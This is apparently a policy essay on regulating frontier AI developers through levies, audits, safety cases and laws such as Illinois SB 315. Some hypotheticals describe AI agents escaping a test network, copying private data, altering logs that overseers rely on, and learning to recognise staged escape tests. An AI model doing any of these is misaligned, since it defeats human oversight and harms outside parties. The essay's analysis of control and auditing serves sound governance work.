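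In this model, the rewards and penalties come from competitors. A careful developer can slow a careless rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or speed up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Doing either also slows the developer itself. If helping a careful rival adds 1 to the rival's speed and takes 0.5 from the helper's, this kind of developer does better than a careless one when the risk is above 67%, down from 78%.

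Han and colleagues found that penalties reduced carelessness under a wider range of conditions than rewards did. But strong penalties discouraged fast development even when the risk was below 33% and speed was worth the risk. Rewards did not, so the researchers recommend rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

That advice depends on the model counting only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth five times the prize, then by the same arithmetic, carelessness would be harmful above a risk of about 6%, instead of 33%. Not knowing the risk would then be a reason for caution. A regulator can also pay rewards or impose penalties without slowing itself down in a race, so the comparison doesn't apply directly to a levy.

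### When a weak rule lowers safety

Many companies adapt someone else's AI model for a particular use, such as medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only these companies can make the product less safe, even though they know how people will use it.

In a simple version of their model, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue. The developer and adapter split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Left alone, each adds 0.25. Now suppose a rule requires the adapter to bring the final product up to 0.38. The developer can stop working on safety, because the adapter will have to do it all:

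| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the adapter backfires. In their worked example, the companies can renegotiate the split and the damage is much smaller, with a minimum of 0.49 lowering safety from 0.50 to 0.49. A rule that requires at least the level of safety the companies would reach voluntarily can't backfire.

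In the last row, where rules apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each company wants the other to do more safety work but can't rely on a promise, and the rules make that promise binding. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

A levy discount for adapters that met an easy standard could have the same effect as the weak rule. But the model assumes that customers pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it exactly. Customers probably pay very little for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The developer may therefore already be doing little to prevent one, in which case a weak rule would have less safety effort to undo.

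### A hypothetical scheme

The following scheme combines a levy with the parts of utility regulation that depend least on measuring catastrophic risk. No government runs it, and all the figures are invented.

A developer with $20 billion in revenue owes a levy of 2%, or $400 million a year. Instead of paying the levy, it can spend the money on safety projects that it has agreed with a regulator in advance. This year's projects include $150 million for monitoring all its agents and $60 million for a gateway that controls their access to the internet. If the developer doesn't complete a project, it pays the government that project's full budget plus 10%. This works like Ofgem's price control deliverables, except that the money comes from the developer instead of captive customers.

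The developer must report incidents and near misses within 72 hours. It pays no penalty for reporting on time, $1 million for each day a report is late, and $400 million for hiding an incident. Independent testers stage escapes and publish how many the developer stopped, but no money depends on the results. The developer gets no bonus for a year without incidents.

In a hypothetical near miss, some AI agents get out of a test network one night. The monitoring system alerts staff after 40 minutes, and they stop the agents before anyone is hurt. The developer reports it the next day and pays nothing. If the developer had been offered a $50 million bonus for a year without incidents, reporting this one would have cost it the bonus.

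But suppose the agents got out because the developer never built the gateway. It owes $66 million for that, and reporting the escape would draw attention to it. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding the gap anyway, reporting raises the expected bill from about $59 million to $66 million. The regulator could waive the extra 10% for developers that admit to unfinished work when they report an incident. The expected bill would then be about $60 million either way. Developers would still be somewhat reluctant to report, because the regulator can't remove the risk of lawsuits or bad publicity.

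**A concealed incident.** Some months later, agents copy private data from another company. The developer's managers expect disclosure to cost $300 million in lawsuits and lost sales. They think that if they stay silent, there is a 25% chance that someone will find out, which would cost $700 million. The expected cost of concealment is therefore $175 million, less than the cost of reporting.

To change that, the penalty would have to be above $900 million, or the chance of discovery above 43%. Automatic copies of network records, held outside the company, and payments to whistleblowers could raise that chance. New York's fine of up to $1 million for a first failure to report would make almost no difference to these managers. The scheme is also weakest for escapes that harm nobody. Information about these would be the most useful, but they may have no witnesses outside the developer, whereas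 the victim of a break-in may notice it, as Hugging Face did.

Suppose a foreign developer of the same size sells similar models but is outside the scheme and does none of this work. If the first developer raises its prices by 2% to cover the cost, it might lose 4% of its business to the rival. Suppose also that each developer starts with a 0.10% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the scheme halves the first developer's risk, and risk is proportional to the amount of business. The combined risk then falls from 0.20% to about 0.15%, even after customers move to the rival.

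But if the rival were much more dangerous, with a 0.5% risk, the scheme would do more harm than good once the first developer lost about 11% of its business. The government could remove the rival's advantage in its own country by charging the levy on everyone's sales there, but it couldn't collect the levy on sales abroad or on models that people download for free. This arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that the first developer cuts corners elsewhere to keep up.

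### What the scheme gives up by not paying for results

Developers usually know more than regulators about how to control their own models. Suppose the agreed work includes a team of people who must approve every risky action before an agent takes it. Halfway through the year, the developer finds that a second AI model catches more dangerous actions at a tenth of the cost. If the developer switches, it may have to return the team's funding unless the regulator agrees to change the plan. A developer whose payment depended on stopping dangerous actions could switch the same day. This flexibility is partly why regulatory markets with targets based on results were proposed.

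A list of agreed work also gives the developer no financial reason to do more than the list requires. Payment for results would keep rewarding improvement, and it would stop a company from collecting money for installing controls that didn't work. The nuclear plants that became safer after they started selling at market prices had no such list, but their owners had more to lose from a shutdown.

Staged escapes would be the best place to try such payments. If testers stage 50 a year and the developer stops 80% of them within an hour, chance would typically move the result by about 6 percentage points, so an improvement to 95% would be fairly easy to detect. At $2 million per point, the developer would earn $30 million for that improvement, and the regulator wouldn't have to understand how the developer had achieved it.

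People would mistake the score for a measure of overall safety. A developer that stopped 95% of staged escapes would advertise the figure, and a government that had paid for it would find it awkward to say that the model might still be dangerous. The score would not measure whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and it might be a poor guide even to real escapes if the model had learned to recognise staged ones. Publishing the score without paying for it carries some of the same risk, but gives the developer less reason to train for the test and the regulator less reason to defend the result.

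The payments would also draw staff away from problems that nobody knew how to score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, and those problems might be worse than the scored ones.

Competition between countries makes this harder. Suppose a control costs a country's leading developer $300 million a year and reduces the expected harm to the world by $500 million. If only a tenth of the victims live in that country, its citizens gain $50 million of protection. A government that considers only its own citizens will want to excuse the developer from the control, especially if it thinks another country is about to overtake it. A payment scheme makes this easy to do quietly, because lowering a target from 95% to 80% looks like a technical adjustment and attracts less attention than repealing a safety law. A generous reward for meeting the lower target could also serve as a subsidy.

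Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that countries need to cooperate when harm crosses borders. Without an agreement, a country with many customers still has some power, because it can require foreign developers to join its scheme before they sell there. It has much less power over a developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and never offers it for sale.

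## Required safety processes and audits instead of payment for results

The hypothetical levy scheme paid for an agreed list of safety work because nobody can measure a developer's overall safety well enough to base payments on it. But to agree on the list, a regulator has to know which controls a developer needs, and the developer usually knows more about that. Management-based regulation makes the company responsible for choosing the controls. The company must analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and usually carry out the plan. Regulators or auditors may then check what it did.

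### Three kinds of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguished three kinds of rule by the stage at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment a company must use or the steps it must take. A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule applies earlier, when the company is planning.

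People sometimes call management rules "performance-based", as The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out, presumably because both kinds let the company choose its methods. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* avoids the confusion by asking whether a rule demands an action or a result, and whether it concerns one hazard or the company's overall risk. For a gas network, the four combinations might be:

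| | One hazard | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Required action | Replace iron mains near buildings | Study how the network could cause a disaster, and run a programme to prevent it |
| Required result | Reach 97% of uncontrolled escapes within an hour | Do not cause an explosion |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends mainly on two things. One is how cheaply the government can measure results. The other is whether the companies are alike and their technology is stable, so that one set of instructions would suit them all:

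| | Similar companies, stable technology | Different companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Rules about actions or results | Rules about results |
| Results costly to measure | Rules about actions | Rules about management |

Rules about results suit power cuts because outages are easy to count and electricity networks differ too much for a regulator to prescribe the same measures for all of them. Explosions are too rare to judge a gas company by, but iron pipes are similar enough that a regulator can order their replacement. Rules requiring safety management processes are for cases where neither approach works because results are hard to measure and companies differ.

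Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in that category. People use it to drive cars, recommend videos and screen job applicants, and harm can come from the data, the training or the way someone uses the product. A fixed rule can easily fail to prevent it. If a regulator bans the use of race as a variable, for instance, a model may still discriminate by learning from postal codes. Coglianese and Crum would have companies document what a system is for and how it could fail, and perhaps pay people to attack it during training to find its weaknesses. They would still allow some fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to someone who asks about self-harm.

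Much of the variety in AI is between uses such as cars, social media and hiring software, so it matters less for frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) puts the number of these developers in the United States at only five to ten. The stronger argument against giving them specific safety instructions is that their technology changes within months, so an instruction written for this year's model may not suit the next.

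### What happened in other industries

American meat inspectors used to rely largely on the sight and smell of carcasses, which don't reveal most microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where they could control them. A plant must set a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitor it, keep records and correct any failure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had imposed a similar process on users of dangerous chemicals in 1992, with compliance audits every three years. Massachusetts requires less of companies that use toxic chemicals. They must write a plan to reduce that use and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they don't have to follow the plan.

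The best statistical evidence comes from rules on toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in 14 states that adopted planning rules in the 1990s. Plants under these rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The extra reduction is usually put at around 30%, and it appears to have faded after about six years. Plants may have found the cheap improvements in their first plans and mostly repeated those plans later. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after planning rules for juice took effect.

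Bennear's figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, better monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify them. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from changes in reporting.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to catastrophes. Suppose a factory could spend $50,000 studying its use of solvents and discover a change that would save it $30,000 and spare its neighbours $200,000 of harm. It won't pay for the study unless it has to. If a rule like Massachusetts's requires the study, the factory will then adopt the change voluntarily, because the change saves it money. But if the study recommends a $300 million control that brings the company no savings, the company probably won't install it. Preventing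 an AI catastrophe looks more like the second case, so a law would have to require companies to carry out their plans as well as write them.

Even a rule that requires both can fail. BP's Texas City refinery had been subject to OSHA's chemical rule for more than a decade when it exploded in 2005, and OSHA fined BP about $21 million afterwards for safety violations. One disaster doesn't show that the rule was useless, since nobody knows how many others it prevented. The National Academies acknowledge that regulation's effect on catastrophic risk can be difficult to measure. So the evidence for management rules, like the evidence for performance incentives, is fairly good for harms that happen every year but thin for catastrophes, which matter most here.

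### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Frontier developers already write safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they will add if a model has those capabilities. For example, a developer might promise stronger security before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator can't run an installation until the safety regulator has accepted its case.

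A developer's safety case might claim that agents in its test network are very unlikely to attack anyone outside. Suppose its tests show that a gateway blocks 95% of attempted escapes and that staff stop 80% of the rest in time. If these protections fail independently, 1% of attempts would succeed. A reviewer would ask what could defeat both protections, such as an agent that alters the logs the staff rely on. If both are defeated this way in 2% of attempts, about 3% would succeed overall. The safety case is useful partly because it shows that the reviewer should challenge the assumption of independence.

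No American state requires a developer to get such an argument accepted before releasing a model. The EU code of practice comes closer. Developers that follow it must send the European Commission a report on each model explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, but they don't have to wait for approval.

### What Illinois requires

California and New York require large developers to publish a framework but do not require an independent audit of whether they comply, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require one. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must register with the state from that date, but they do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a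 year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies these duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the developer:

- sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- chooses protections and reviews whether they are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
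- manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers.

The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

An auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

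The audit therefore tests whether the developer kept promises that it chose itself. A company that thinks its thresholds are too strict can relax them, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. An auditor could then truthfully report full compliance with a much less demanding framework. According to the ratings described earlier, four leading developers had already weakened or dropped promises to pause.

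Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer that skipped it every year might save money, unless the attorney general could penalize the developer separately for the missing report. Bad publicity would probably deter a large company more than the penalties.

### Europe, Washington and California

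The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The code also calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

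President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to reports by the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, but it could still matter if buyers or insurers start asking for the audit reports.

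AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct by them. SB 813, another California bill from that year, would, as introduced, let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

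### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest argument for giving developers legal protection in exchange for verified safety practices. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would verify that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer under tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for injuries.

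Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try out different standards and ways of checking. Joining is voluntary, so the system would also have to compete with existing law, and developers could stay out if it worked badly.

That choice also limits how strict the standard can be. A developer gains from joining only if

Expected misuse liability avoided > extra cost of certification and compliance

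A developer that expects to pay $30 million a year over misuse won't accept a standard that costs an additional $50 million, even if the standard would prevent $500 million of harm to the public. The judgment-proof problem makes this worse, because the developer doesn't count harm it couldn't afford to pay for. Some developers might accept a stricter standard to please customers, but they are probably the ones that already take more care.

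Private bodies might also compete by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government that can recognise poor certification. The models of private regulators in the previous section led to the same requirement. The protection from lawsuits is at least limited to misuse by customers. Nobody was misusing OpenAI's models when the models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, so such a certificate would presumably leave Hugging Face free to sue.

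### Regulating the company as a whole

A law also has to define whom it covers. Many set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, typically 10²⁶ operations, as a proxy for how dangerous the model could be. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to that danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it used more computing time to answer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

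The computing power that counts toward the threshold is also hard to calculate. Illinois counts later training as well as the original run, so a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations of original training and 0.2 × 10²⁶ of later training is over the threshold. But it is unclear whether to count training runs that failed and had to restart, or the computing power that another model used to generate the training data. Developers would have reason to argue for whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

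Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. The rules would apply to everything the company does, including its internal tests, its small models, and how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by employees. A utility's licence obligations likewise apply to the company rather than to each pipe.

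A spending threshold has gaps too. A small company could download and modify a powerful model, and a cheaper training method could let a newcomer match the leaders for much less money. But a company's total spending is easier to audit than the operations used to train one model, and it doesn't change every time the company retrains one. Illinois combines the two approaches. Its law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. The revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers.

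### Paperwork and paid auditors

Critics of management rules object that companies will produce impressive documents and change nothing. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that organisations can "go through the motions", writing plans only because the law requires them.

Required safety processes can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

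Coglianese and Crum reply that regulators or third parties must audit the process continually. Audits help only if the auditor is willing to report problems. In Illinois, a developer can't pay an auditor less for a critical report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. If an auditor earns $5 million a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years, being replaced after its first report would mean losing $45 million in expected fees.

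Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful when they were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and checked with repeat measurements. Illinois requires none of these safeguards. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect the auditors' fees the same way and choose the auditors itself. There may be too few qualified firms for random assignment at first, and many of their staff will have worked for the developers they audit, but part of each audit could still be repeated.

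A regulator can also require auditors to look beyond the documents. Reading a developer's plan for stopping escaped agents shows only that the plan exists, so an auditor could stage an escape on a Sunday night to see whether anyone follows it. The National Academies found that regulators usually combine management rules with specific rules about known hazards, and that regulators need the capacity for audits and field inspections. For AI, a few fixed requirements, such as keeping network records outside the developer's control, would let auditors check material the developer didn't write.

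### Combining safety rules with price control

Utility regulation can combine management rules with ratemaking. One agency can set the safety minimum while another decides how much customers should pay for it, as with Britain's iron mains.

Once the safety regulator has approved a gas company's plan to replace old pipe, the economic regulator can fund the work as a price control deliverable, which requires the company to return the money for any pipe it doesn't replace. The company then gains nothing by leaving pipe in the ground, but it has a reason to work efficiently because it keeps a share of any savings. It might still save money through poor workmanship, so the safety regulator should inspect the joints before the company can keep that share.

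Audits, training and risk analysis are harder to fund this way, because a company can do them badly and still appear to have completed them. A "use it or lose it" allowance suits them better, since the company can't keep unspent money as profit. The allowance should not cover fines, because customers would then pay for the company's violations. Any performance incentive should apply only to results above the minimum, so that managers can't weigh the cost of a breach against the savings.

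Dividing the work between two regulators can lead to too much or too little spending on safety. A safety regulator that doesn't set prices may demand £100 million of work to prevent £10 million of expected harm, and an economic regulator that won't be blamed for an explosion may fund too little. The two need to agree on the safety programme before each price review. They should also avoid tying revenue to inspectors' ratings, which Zech warned against.

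Only the first half of this arrangement carries over easily to AI. A government can set a minimum safety standard for every developer that sells in its territory and charge those developers for the inspectors. But no economic regulator can guarantee that developers will recover the cost of meeting the standard from their customers. A developer that loses business to a rival that isn't subject to the rules has to pay for its safety work from its own profits or its investors' money, and it will press the government to lower the standard.
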